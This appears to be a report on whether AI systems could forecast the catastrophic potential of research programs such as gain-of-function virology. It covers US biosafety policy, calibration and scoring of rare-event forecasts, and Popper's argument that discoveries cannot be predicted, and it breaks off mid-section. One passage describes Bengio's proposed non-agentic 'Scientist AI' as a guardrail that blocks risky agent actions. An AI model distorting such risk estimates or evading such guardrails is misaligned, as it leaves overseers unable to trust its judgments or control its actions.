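# Using advanced AI to forecast the catastrophic potential of research programs

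## How dangerous research is reviewed today, and where AI would come in

Forecasting the catastrophic potential of research means judging, before anyone has done the work, whether its results could help to kill very large numbers of people. Governments and funders have made such judgments for decades. The US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued its first rules on genetic engineering nearly fifty years ago, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft of new biosafety rules. Until now, scientists, committees and officials have read research plans and estimated where they might lead. Several researchers and institutes now propose giving part of this reviewing to AI.

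In this report, a research program is a connected series of studies on one question or method, ranging from a single grant to a whole field. Its catastrophic potential is the chance that its results, by accident or misuse, contribute to mass death or comparable harm. A hazard forecaster is any AI system that estimates this chance for research nobody has done yet. The case for building one depends on whether it can judge better than the human reviewers who do the job now, and whether anyone can check its judgments without carrying out the dangerous research.

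### How legitimate research becomes dangerous

The standard example is research on H5N1 bird flu, which has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes from one person to another. Around 2011, two virologists, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, tested whether the virus could gain that ability. Each produced an altered version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to help protect people, because health agencies can watch for dangerous changes in nature if they know which ones to look for. But the results also described a step towards a pandemic virus. An American advisory board first urged the journals to hold back details, then changed its mind, and both papers came out in 2012.

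Work like this is gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains that scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other countermeasures. It is also dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Wain-Hobson (2026), a critic of the ferret experiments, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the two teams turned bird flu into a new human pathogen. That goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has tested the altered viruses in people, but it conveys why the experiments frightened other virologists.

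An accident requires only a leak, whereas misuse requires someone who wants to do harm and has the skill to follow the published account. In a New York Times essay, the molecular biologist Alina Chan cites a review in *The Lancet Microbe* that found roughly 300 laboratory workers infected between 2000 and 2021 with the pathogens they were studying. This report takes her figures from The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*. The Defender has an anti-vaccine agenda, but the review is real, and its count is probably too low because laboratories report such infections voluntarily. One infected worker does not usually lead to a pandemic, but the same mishap could cause one if the agent spread easily and few people were immune to it.

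Safety specialists distinguish hazard, the capacity to cause harm, from risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is and how far it would reach. A deadly virus in a sealed freezer is a grave hazard but a small risk. Moving it to a crowded laboratory with careless staff raises the risk without changing the hazard. A reviewer can identify a hazard mostly by knowing the science, but estimating a risk also means guessing at laboratory practice, who will read the results and what those readers want. Catastrophic potential is the chance of a catastrophe, so a hazard forecaster, despite its name, has to estimate risk, which is the harder task.

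In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for catching such research in advance instead of relying on governments to regulate whatever comes out of it. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Building one turned out to take rare materials and a large industrial effort, but physicists had no guarantee of that before they did the research. If it had taken only materials that anyone can buy, a single angry person could have destroyed a city, and nobody could have withdrawn the knowledge once it was out.

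Bostrom offers this as a hypothesis. He cannot show that the urn holds a black ball, and someone who thinks defences generally keep pace with weapons will be less alarmed. He also doubts that steering science is enough, because permanently preventing a discovery would require almost every capable laboratory in the world to refrain from pursuing it. He therefore puts more weight on stronger policing and global governance, which many readers find as frightening as the danger itself. By his argument, the value of an early warning depends on what people do with the extra time.

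### One proposal under the July 2026 policy

The United States has rewritten its rules for this research several times. The Obama administration paused gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, the first Trump administration reopened funding in 2017 with a panel to vet the riskiest experiments, and the Biden administration issued a new framework in 2024 (Reason, 2025). In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace that framework within 120 days, but this took more than fourteen months. In the meantime, the Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that it was unclear which rules applied.

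The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. To count as such, a study must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, which include greater transmissibility, a changed range of hosts, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct agent. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. A second class, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers studies that could produce one of these outcomes, and these may receive money after outside review. The policy defines "could" to mean that experts in the field would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, rather than consider it technically possible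 but highly unlikely. The procedure therefore already depends on a forecast, though it doesn't require anyone to give a numerical probability.

A university team might, for example, plan to compare altered versions of a farm-animal virus in the laboratory to learn why it sometimes infects people. The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, makes the first decision. She must compare the plan with the definitions and attest in writing whether it meets them.

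Suppose she answers that it might. Her university must have an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who know the life sciences well enough to judge the work and have no conflict of interest. She and the committee write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before she submits the application. If the funding agency is interested, they also write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, which the agency passes to the independent third-party review body. This is a single panel for the whole federal government, with members from microbiology, medicine, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and other fields. It should send its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in urgent cases. The panel makes sure that the study, with whatever changes the plan imposes, stays outside the prohibited class. It cannot license dangerous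 work. If the team gets its grant, the university committee checks on it at least once a year, and if the work may have entered the prohibited class, the investigator must stop and report within 24 hours.

If she instead attests that her plan raises no concern, the agency's staff should look over the attestation and catch mistakes. The third-party body "may" also audit a random selection of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. At least three in four will therefore get no audit, and because the audits are optional, the policy permits a year with none.

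The prohibition does not cover most purely computational research. Researchers may design a dangerous agent on a computer unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern, but the rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify that agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor the intersection of AI and biology, but the policy does not ban AI in hazardous projects (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey want more than monitoring. In a *Nature* article that appears in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they argue that rules on dual-use research should take account of the new risks that AI brings.

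The policy has been put into practice slowly. The third-party body was due within 90 days, by 18 October. The policy gives two deadlines for agency guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days further on. The NIH is working to the shorter one, which ran out on 17 November, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all flagged projects paused until the NIH's own requirements are in place. A week after the NIH deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep monitoring for guidance. The list was current enough to include NIH guidance of 13 November on buying synthetic DNA, but it contained no sign that the third-party body exists. As far as the public record shows, no proposal has yet gone through the whole review process.

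### Where human review is weak

The procedure begins with a researcher judging her own work. There is a decent argument for this, since she knows the experiment better than any outsider, and Wain-Hobson welcomes the weight it places on her. But a "yes" brings a committee, two rounds of analysis, a wait of perhaps three months and possibly a refusal, while a "no" brings at most a one-in-four chance of an audit. The penalty for a false answer, up to five years without federal life-science funding, should deter deliberate lying. It does less to prevent honest mistakes, because someone who has spent a career trying to cure a disease may not imagine how a stranger would use her results. The later stages only partly correct for this, since the investigator helps to write the assessments that the outside panel reads. In the essay that The Defender reports, Chan calls for an independent regulator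 to write and enforce binding rules, so that neither scientists nor their funders police themselves.

Vague wording makes self-assessment harder. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of this research, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on its reception. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The projects already on hold lend some support to the concern about strictness. US agencies stopped 40 of them in 2025, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Some of the others are antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. If stopping these projects was a mistake, these false alarms also harm patients.

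The policy has little control over privately funded research. Its prohibition covers federal funding, and the U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all research of the prohibited kind would require new legislation. A university that receives federal life-science funds must check its privately funded projects against the same definitions and report the dangerous ones each year, but the policy only strongly encourages company and foundation laboratories without federal money to do the same. It does not cover laboratories funded by other governments.

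Time is also a constraint, because one panel is to serve every federal agency, and most of its members, who will be specialists and officials, presumably have other jobs. Ordinary scientific review is already short of time. According to Harvard Medical School's list, most NIH review meetings now discuss 30–35% of applications, down from half. Those meetings judge scientific merit, not danger, so the comparison is loose, but both kinds of review depend on busy experts reading long documents carefully. Truly dangerous proposals are also rare, which makes it hard for reviewers to stay attentive.

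Another weakness is that reviewers see one proposal at a time. Five laboratories may each run an unremarkable study, and together the studies may amount to a project that no committee would have approved. The policy requires investigators to watch their own projects for drift, but no one is responsible for assessing where the whole line of work is heading.

### Three jobs for AI

AI could enter at three different places, and people who discuss "AI review of dangerous research" often run them together.

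The use of AI closest to current practice is screening, which means sorting documents into those that need closer review and those that do not. The third-party body may audit a quarter of negative attestations at most, but a language model could read all of them, along with their proposals, and pass the doubtful ones to human experts. It could also give the investigator a second opinion before she signs. For either task, the model needs a more precise criterion than "significant negative societal consequences". *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research institute RAND, recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research, which both experts and AI systems could apply. Defining the criteria first seems right, because if two careful experts read the same definition and disagree,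 a model trained on their verdicts will learn the disagreement. Even with clearer criteria, a model that reads only the proposal depends, as a human reader does, on what the investigator chose to write in it. Researchers have only begun to measure how well such screening works.

Scanning for emerging hazards starts from a field or from the whole of science. The system would read new papers, patents and grants and look for lines of work that are becoming dangerous, including cases like the five innocent studies. This is the use closest to what *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes. The paper comes from Forethought, a research group concerned with how the world will handle advanced AI, and it lists forecasting tools among the applications most worth speeding up, especially for "novel technological developments and their strategic implications". Forethought argues that AI progress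 will produce both dangerous and protective capabilities, and that because the field moves fast, even a small head start could mean a protective tool exists before the danger it addresses. Developers could gain that head start by curating data, defining good tests and securing computing power. Forethought guesses that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools.

The proposal covers more than hazard forecasting, and its one item on biological screening aims to stop people from synthesising dangerous viruses, which means checking materials rather than research plans. The proposal also relies heavily on the idea that a system could earn trust through a strong general track record. Forecasters build such records on questions that are settled often, such as elections and prices. A good record there is some evidence of sound judgment, but it may not predict performance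 on one-off discoveries, in fields where almost every alarm will look false for years.

Simulating where research leads is the most ambitious of the three jobs. An AI system would predict the result of an experiment before anyone ran it, or would carry a line of research forward on a computer or in isolation, so that overseers could see where it leads before anyone pursued it openly. This is usually called contained exploration. Reviewers now judge where research will lead by intuition, and of the three jobs, simulation would come closest to answering that question. It is also the most likely to create the danger it is meant to detect, because a simulation good enough to show that a modified agent would be dangerous is already a partial design for that agent. Under the July 2026 policy, most such work would fall within the computational exemption.

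*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and his colleagues, proposes a system that could serve for both screening and simulation. This "Scientist AI" is non-agentic, meaning that it has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. One part of it builds theories that could explain the available data, and another answers questions with probabilities by weighing those theories against each other. One proposed use is as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance exceeds a set limit. The same method could be used to forecast the hazards of a proposed experiment. A system with no goals would have no reason to distort its answers, which matters more as AI systems do more of the research under review. But Scientist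 AI is still only a design, and a lack of goals would not make its probabilities accurate. Truthful answers about danger could also help someone who wants to cause harm, so any such system would need limits on who may see its output.

All three jobs are limited by the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains nothing. Without newer documents, a model trained on text up to the end of 2025 would apply the 2024 rules to our university team, because the policy of July 2026 came after its training data ends. It would also miss any paper published since, and the paper that turns a harmless proposal into a dangerous one may be only a month old. Developers can fix much of this for screening by supplying recent documents along with the question. The cutoff is a bigger problem for scanning, which looks for what has just changed. The cutoff is also useful in one way, because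 researchers can ask the model to predict later discoveries that its training data cannot include.

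## Writing a hazard forecast that can later be checked

People can judge a forecaster, human or machine, only on predictions that events could have proved wrong. The claim "This research is dangerous" can't be tested this way because it specifies no event, date or probability. If nothing goes wrong for twenty years, its author can still say that the danger was real and the world was lucky.

Adding a word for likelihood does little to make a forecast easier to check. The essay *Communicating Uncertainty* gives an example from 1951, when American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The phrase "non-trivial likelihood" in the July 2026 policy is just as vague. Two members of a review committee could agree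 that a study meets that standard while one means a 20% chance and the other means 0.1%.

The same essay reproduces a question whose answer could be checked. In October 2005 Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues asked experts how likely H5N1 was to become an efficient human-to-human transmitter within three years, defining "efficient" as spreading through at least two generations of human cases. Most public-health experts said around 10%. Three years later, it had not happened. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so this one didn't refute theirs. Over many questions, though, events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Weather forecasters are well calibrated for rain, according to the essay, but the foreign-policy experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock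 followed for years were generally overconfident.

### The same question, with and without the money

For the university team that wants to compare altered versions of a farm-animal virus, a checkable question would be whether any laboratory will publish, by the end of 2031, an altered version of that virus with one of the policy's seven outcomes. The forecaster answers it twice, once assuming the agency funds the program and once assuming it refuses. Someone also has to name in advance who will rule on unclear cases.

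One reason for the two answers is that a warning can stop the research. If a forecaster predicts a dangerous result and the agency therefore withholds the money, the result may never appear, and the forecast will look wrong even if it was sound. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), a mathematical paper on forecasts that affect their own outcomes, recommends forecasting the outcome under each possible condition. Climate scientists already do this when they project temperatures for several levels of greenhouse gas emissions.

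Only one of the two forecasts, for funding the research and for refusing it, can ever be checked. This also weakens the incentive to be honest. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains why for markets in which traders forecast the result of each option before an organisation picks one. If the organisation always picks the option with the best forecast, traders may gain by misreporting. Giving every option some chance of being chosen solves this. A research funder would then have to approve a few worrying proposals by lottery. Nobody should do that with the worst proposals, but it might be defensible for borderline ones that the agency could reasonably fund or refuse. Agencies also tend to back strong teams in busy fields, where the result was more likely even without their money, and a lottery would separate the effect of the funding from the effect of that selection.

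### From a result to a death toll

A published result is still far from a catastrophe, so the forecast needs several more steps. The numbers below are invented only to show the arithmetic.

| Factor | Invented estimate | When the answer could be known |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reaches the result within five years, with the program funded | 0.20 | After five years, if the agency pays |
| Someone reaches it within five years without the program | 0.12 | After five years, if the agency refuses |
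| The result is usable for serious harm | 0.01 | Sometimes, from expert study or safe trials |
| A usable result leads to disaster, through misuse or escape | 0.05 | Perhaps never |
| Deaths in such a disaster | 10 million | Only after one |

Added expected deaths = (0.20 − 0.12) × 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 400

The subtraction matters because other laboratories may reach the same result anyway, and refusing this grant would not prevent that part of the danger. It also does not show timing. If rivals would have reached the result in year seven, the program has brought the danger forward by a few years rather than created it, and a fair estimate should count only the harm done before then.

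The three probabilities multiplied here are 0.08, 0.01 and 0.05. If each could be three times too high or too low, and all three errors went the same way, the estimate of 400 deaths could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction, giving a range of about 15 to 10,800. Independent errors would partly cancel, giving a range closer to 60 to 2,700, but a forecaster who is too pessimistic about one step is probably too pessimistic about the others. Both ranges treat the 10 million as known.

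The estimate should also state the added chance of disaster, here one in 25,000, along with the expected deaths. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, points out that a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths and a 99.9% chance of one death have the same expected number of deaths, though hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the expected deaths from laboratory work on transmissible flu strains. They began with four recorded infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2% per laboratory-year. They multiplied this by a 5–60% chance that an infected worker starts a global spread, which gave a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. To estimate the death toll of a pandemic, they multiplied the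 share of people infected (24–38%) by a world population of 7 billion and a fatality rate of 1–60%. Combining the death toll with the chance of a pandemic gave 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. They noted that this might be too high, for reasons such as better-protected laboratories and the doubtful step from ferrets to people, or too low, for reasons such as looser standards in other countries.

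They printed every factor, so a reader can check their arithmetic. The phrase that opens the same paper, "extraordinary potential risks", can't be checked this way. They give the smallest pandemic as 2 million deaths, but 24% of 7 billion people at 1% fatality is about 17 million. Their final figure of 2,000 fits the larger number, so they probably meant 20 million. Rozell repeated the 2 million figure, and so did the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), a summary of the symposium where Lipsitch presented the calculation.

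Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the ferret experiments, started from the same infection record and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. The two estimates differ more than a millionfold, and most of the gap comes from the chance that a worker catches the virus. Fouchier put that chance below one in 10 million per person per year, citing his laboratory's barriers, vaccinations and drugs. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that he had mishandled the absence of recorded accidents. They were right on the general point, because 30 years without an accident are still compatible with a yearly risk near 10%.

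### Scoring a forecast of something rare

Once the outcomes are known, a scoring rule can be used to grade each forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast again scores 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. Both rules are "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe.

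The Brier score barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare events from useless ones. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is one in 10,000. A forecaster who always answers "zero" never warns of anything, yet scores 0.0001 on average, which is almost perfect. A forecaster who correctly says one in 10,000 scores 0.00009999. The difference is a hundred-millionth, which no realistic test would detect. This weakness also affects much more common events. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of zero and one in four for an event with a true chance of one in ten. The forecast of zero gets the better score, although it rules out something that happens regularly.

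In theory, the logarithmic score fixes this by separating very low probabilities from extremely low ones. If the disaster occurs, the forecaster who said one in 10,000 gets −9.2, the one who said one in a million gets −13.8, and the one who said zero gets minus infinity, which no later success can offset. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the rule to anyone who cares about that difference. Seismologists have the same problem, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) concludes that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous, but hazard forecasting isn't one of them.

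Some critics find an infinite penalty too harsh, and developers who train a model on the scores need finite numbers. One way to keep the scores finite is to set a floor, such as treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves that a score with this floor no longer rewards honest reports. A model that estimates a danger's probability at one in 10,000 would do best to report zero, because the penalty is the same if the danger occurs and the score is slightly better if it doesn't. A developer who used this floor would train a hazard forecaster to ignore the rare dangers it was built to forecast.

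Even the pure logarithmic score cannot distinguish the two forecasters until the disaster happens. Given a thousand independent questions, each with a one-in-10,000 chance, there is a 90% chance that none of the events occurs. In that case, the forecaster who said zero every time has a perfect record under both scoring rules. Even for common events, a hundred questions are not enough to show reliably which contestants are more accurate, according to *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019).

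### What a few years can settle

Nobody can be calibrated on catastrophes, so the practical approach is to score forecasts of the early steps that could lead to one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) takes the same view of forecasting the arrival of AI that matches people in every area, and proposes regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. For hazardous research, the milestones would be results, such as whether a method worked or whether a second laboratory repeated it. A forecaster could build up hundreds of scored forecasts in a few years, most of them about harmless work.

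AI can help write forecasting questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that turns news articles into dated questions with rules for settling them. Its instructions specify events with a probability between 5% and 95%. That range is sensible for ranking forecasters quickly. In the invented example, it would admit the forecasts of 0.20 and 0.12 but exclude the 0.01.

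A forecast that a result could be used for harm can be partly checked, because it depends on how much skill a person would need, and a trial can measure skill on safe tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic laboratory work, some with only the internet and some also with language models from summer 2025. Beforehand, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete the three main tasks. Their median guess for the group with AI was 27%, but only 5.2% did. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest and virologists did worst, though these groups were small. The trial provides little evidence about newer models, but it revealed a large forecasting error within months.

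The same people also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost a trillion dollars. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Those who had predicted the trial best gave a similar figure, 0.18%. So knowing who did well on the checkable question did little to settle the more important question of how likely such an outbreak is.

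If 2028 passes without an outbreak, that will barely help show which forecast was better. The forecaster who said 0.005% gave that outcome a probability of 99.995%, and the one who said 1% gave it 99%. It would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.01, although the two estimates differ 200-fold.

For the last step, from a usable result to a disaster, there is a record of accidents but almost none of deliberate misuse. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 documented exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories. At a symposium summarised by the National Academies, the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz said that optimists read the small number of biological attacks as a sign that terrorists don't want such weapons, while pessimists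 read them as a warning of what is coming. Any probability for misuse depends on one of these readings, and it is hard to know whether indirect evidence could ever show which is right.

### The charge of false precision

Fouchier responded to Lipsitch's figures at the symposium by saying, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Rozell makes the complaint more carefully. He thinks quantitative assessment works when data are plentiful and people share values. Where data are sparse, as in this research, he expects that "putting a number on a subjective quantity only engenders suspicion". Even the choice to count deaths rather than years of life lost is a value judgment, because it favours some people's interests over others'.

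A committee that approves or refuses a study has judged whether the danger is small enough, even if it never states a probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an analysis of catastrophe from advanced AI, gives rough probabilities on the grounds that they communicate a best guess and make disagreement more productive than a phrase like "significant risk" does. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complains that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to block any attempt to give numbers.

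Stating the factors behind a forecast also lets others correct them. In a government-commissioned assessment, Gryphon Scientific estimated the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in this kind of American research at 0.002% to 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubled that to include misuse, then multiplied by four on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the work, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% worldwide. A reader who thinks the United States does half the work can multiply by two instead, which halves the result.

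The objection holds for a bare "400 expected deaths". Without the range of 15 to 10,800, that figure would mislead a funding agency more than "we don't know" would. But a forecaster with errors that large could still be useful for comparing programs, provided the errors are similar across them. If the forecaster overstates the chance of misuse threefold for every virus study, the ranking of those studies doesn't change. The ranking becomes unreliable when the errors differ between programs, which is most likely for a new kind of research with no track record.

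## Whether future discoveries can be predicted at all

The forecasts described so far depend on being able to estimate the probability of a discovery before anyone has made it. In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no person or machine can predict the growth of scientific knowledge. If the strongest form of his claim is right, a hazard forecaster could not work, however much data and computing power it had.

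### Popper's argument

Popper's target was historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws which allow us to foretell its course, as Marxists claimed to foretell the fall of capitalism. He gave his case in five steps in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
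3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore, the basic aim of historicism is mistaken.

Popper's argument depends mostly on its second step. His reason for it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains that if someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery.

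Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, but he claimed to have one. The proof was meant to show that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it would get the answer only once it had produced the result, too late for it to count as a prediction. He extended this to groups, arguing that scientists who exchange results form one large predictor, so no society can predict its own future knowledge.

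The proof appears in *The Open Universe*, published in 1982. According to the London Review of Books' *The Open Universe*, it had reached that form by 1962. *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera* (Baczyński, 1999) follows the proof closely. Popper starts from an intelligence imagined by the French mathematician Laplace, which knows the position of everything and every force in nature and can therefore calculate the whole future. Popper turns this intelligence into a machine inside the world, where it must obey physical laws and work from measurements of limited precision. He argues that such a machine can never predict all its own future states, so it can't fully predict its effects on its surroundings either. He compares it to a person drawing a plan of the room he is sitting in, who can never complete the plan because it cannot show the stroke he is making at that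 moment.

Popper also tried to rule out two ways someone might still predict future discoveries. Scientists might forecast which theories they will come to accept, but hearing the forecast could change what they accept. Someone might instead predict only the marks a future author will put on paper, without understanding them, but she could then write those marks down today, and they could have their effects now.

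Alasdair MacIntyre gave the idea its best-known form in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is, so he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it himself. MacIntyre limits the claim to inventions that require a radically new concept, which makes it narrower than Popper's and harder to rebut.

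### Testing the premises

Few critics deny the first premise, that knowledge shapes history, but it is loosely worded. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, points out that it refers to human knowledge in general, while the second premise covers only scientific knowledge. He wants to defend a kind of history based on intuition, but the gap matters for hazards too. Whether a dangerous result leads to a disaster also depends on people's skills, money and intentions, which the second premise does not cover. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some critics but concludes that Popper's argument rests on a weak form of historicism, because the first premise is a general claim about what drives history.

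The step from the two premises to the conclusion can also be challenged. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, the argument would show at most that we cannot know all the important developments to come, and we might still know some of them. Popper's defenders can reply that an unforeseen discovery could upset any prediction. McDonough's example is Malthus, who predicted mass starvation as populations grew and could not foresee how much farming would improve. The possibility of such discoveries is a good reason to be uncertain about a prediction, but a forecaster can express that uncertainty as a probability.

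The same essay's main objection is to the second premise, which it considers true only by definition. Suppose a professor tells his students that they will get some exam answers wrong because they can't know the answers they don't know. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions whose answers they don't know. In the same way, if "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, then nobody has it yet, but people may still correctly predict what scientists will later accept. How much of science will come as a surprise is a question of fact, and the essay agrees that a lot of it will.

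One of Popper's favourite examples also counts against a strong reading of the second premise. In the 1840s Adams and Leverrier each calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unseen planet must be, and Galle then found Neptune close to that position. Adams and Leverrier had predicted the discovery without making it, because their result was a well-supported guess until Galle looked. Many predictions in the laboratory sciences are like this. MacIntyre's example is different because a good description of a wheel is already the invention, whereas a description of an altered virus doesn't settle whether the virus spreads.

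According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper's answer to examples from astronomy was that long-range predictions work only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. The solar system is one of the few such systems. Virologists have nothing as reliable as Newton's mechanics, so we should expect their predictions to be much worse than Leverrier's, though they can still be better than none.

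People can also predict that a problem will be solved before they know how to solve it. Mises Wire notes that some people at the start of the twentieth century expected television, although they could not have built a set. A forecaster only needs to be able to state a question to put a probability on its answer, and experimenters often fix the possible answers before they begin. Fouchier and Kawaoka asked whether H5N1 could pass through the air between ferrets, and in 2010 a virologist could have put a probability on "yes" without naming any mutations. The question about the farm-animal virus in the previous section has the same form.

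Popper's proof concerns a predictor and its own results. It does not rule out one scientist foreseeing what another will find, as a supervisor often does with a student's project. Popper extended the proof to whole societies, but the extension shows only that a society cannot predict everything it will know. One part of a society may still predict some of another part's results. Similarly, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running, but programmers can prove that many particular programs will stop. According to Baczyński, Popper's predictor can still make predictions that are coarse enough to leave out its own influence on events. A system that reads grant applications has most of this influence through the funding decision, so giving one forecast for each possible decision accounts for much of it.

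A defender of Popper could still argue on practical grounds that reliably foreseeing someone else's discoveries requires knowing nearly everything that might shape that person's thinking, which no human could manage. This argument was strong in the 1950s but is weaker against an AI system that has read much of the published literature, although laboratories know a good deal that they never publish.

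### When several people make the same discovery

People often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that discoveries are to some extent predictable. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1961 the sociologist Robert K. Merton reported on 264 such cases that he had studied with Elinor Barber. Two people or teams had made the discovery independently in 179 of them, three in 51, and four in 17. Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that for many discoveries credited to one person, others were pursuing the same result and stopped when they heard it had been found.

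The discoverers probably shared something, such as earlier results or a new instrument, that made the discovery possible. Herbert Marcuse had already made a general version of this point against the second premise in *Historical Laws*, his review of Popper's book. He accepted that knowledge influences history but replied that history also shapes the growth of knowledge. Someone who studies present conditions closely should therefore be able to say something about what comes next.

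Merton's figures do not show that any particular discovery was inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. By chance alone, about 184 apples would be chosen by two people, 61 by three and 15 by four, close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17, but about 368 would be left on the tree. Price chose the number of apples to fit the data, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks, and historians dispute whether some of the "same" discoveries really were the same. The model still shows that multiple discoveries could be common even if many discoveries within reach were never made. It supports estimating a probability that a rival laboratory will make a discovery first, like the invented 0.12 in the previous section, but not treating that as certain.

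### Content, arrival and harm

An agency could ask a hazard forecaster what a discovery will contain, whether and when it will arrive, or what kind of harm it would make possible. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments apply very differently to these questions, as the history of the atomic bomb illustrates.

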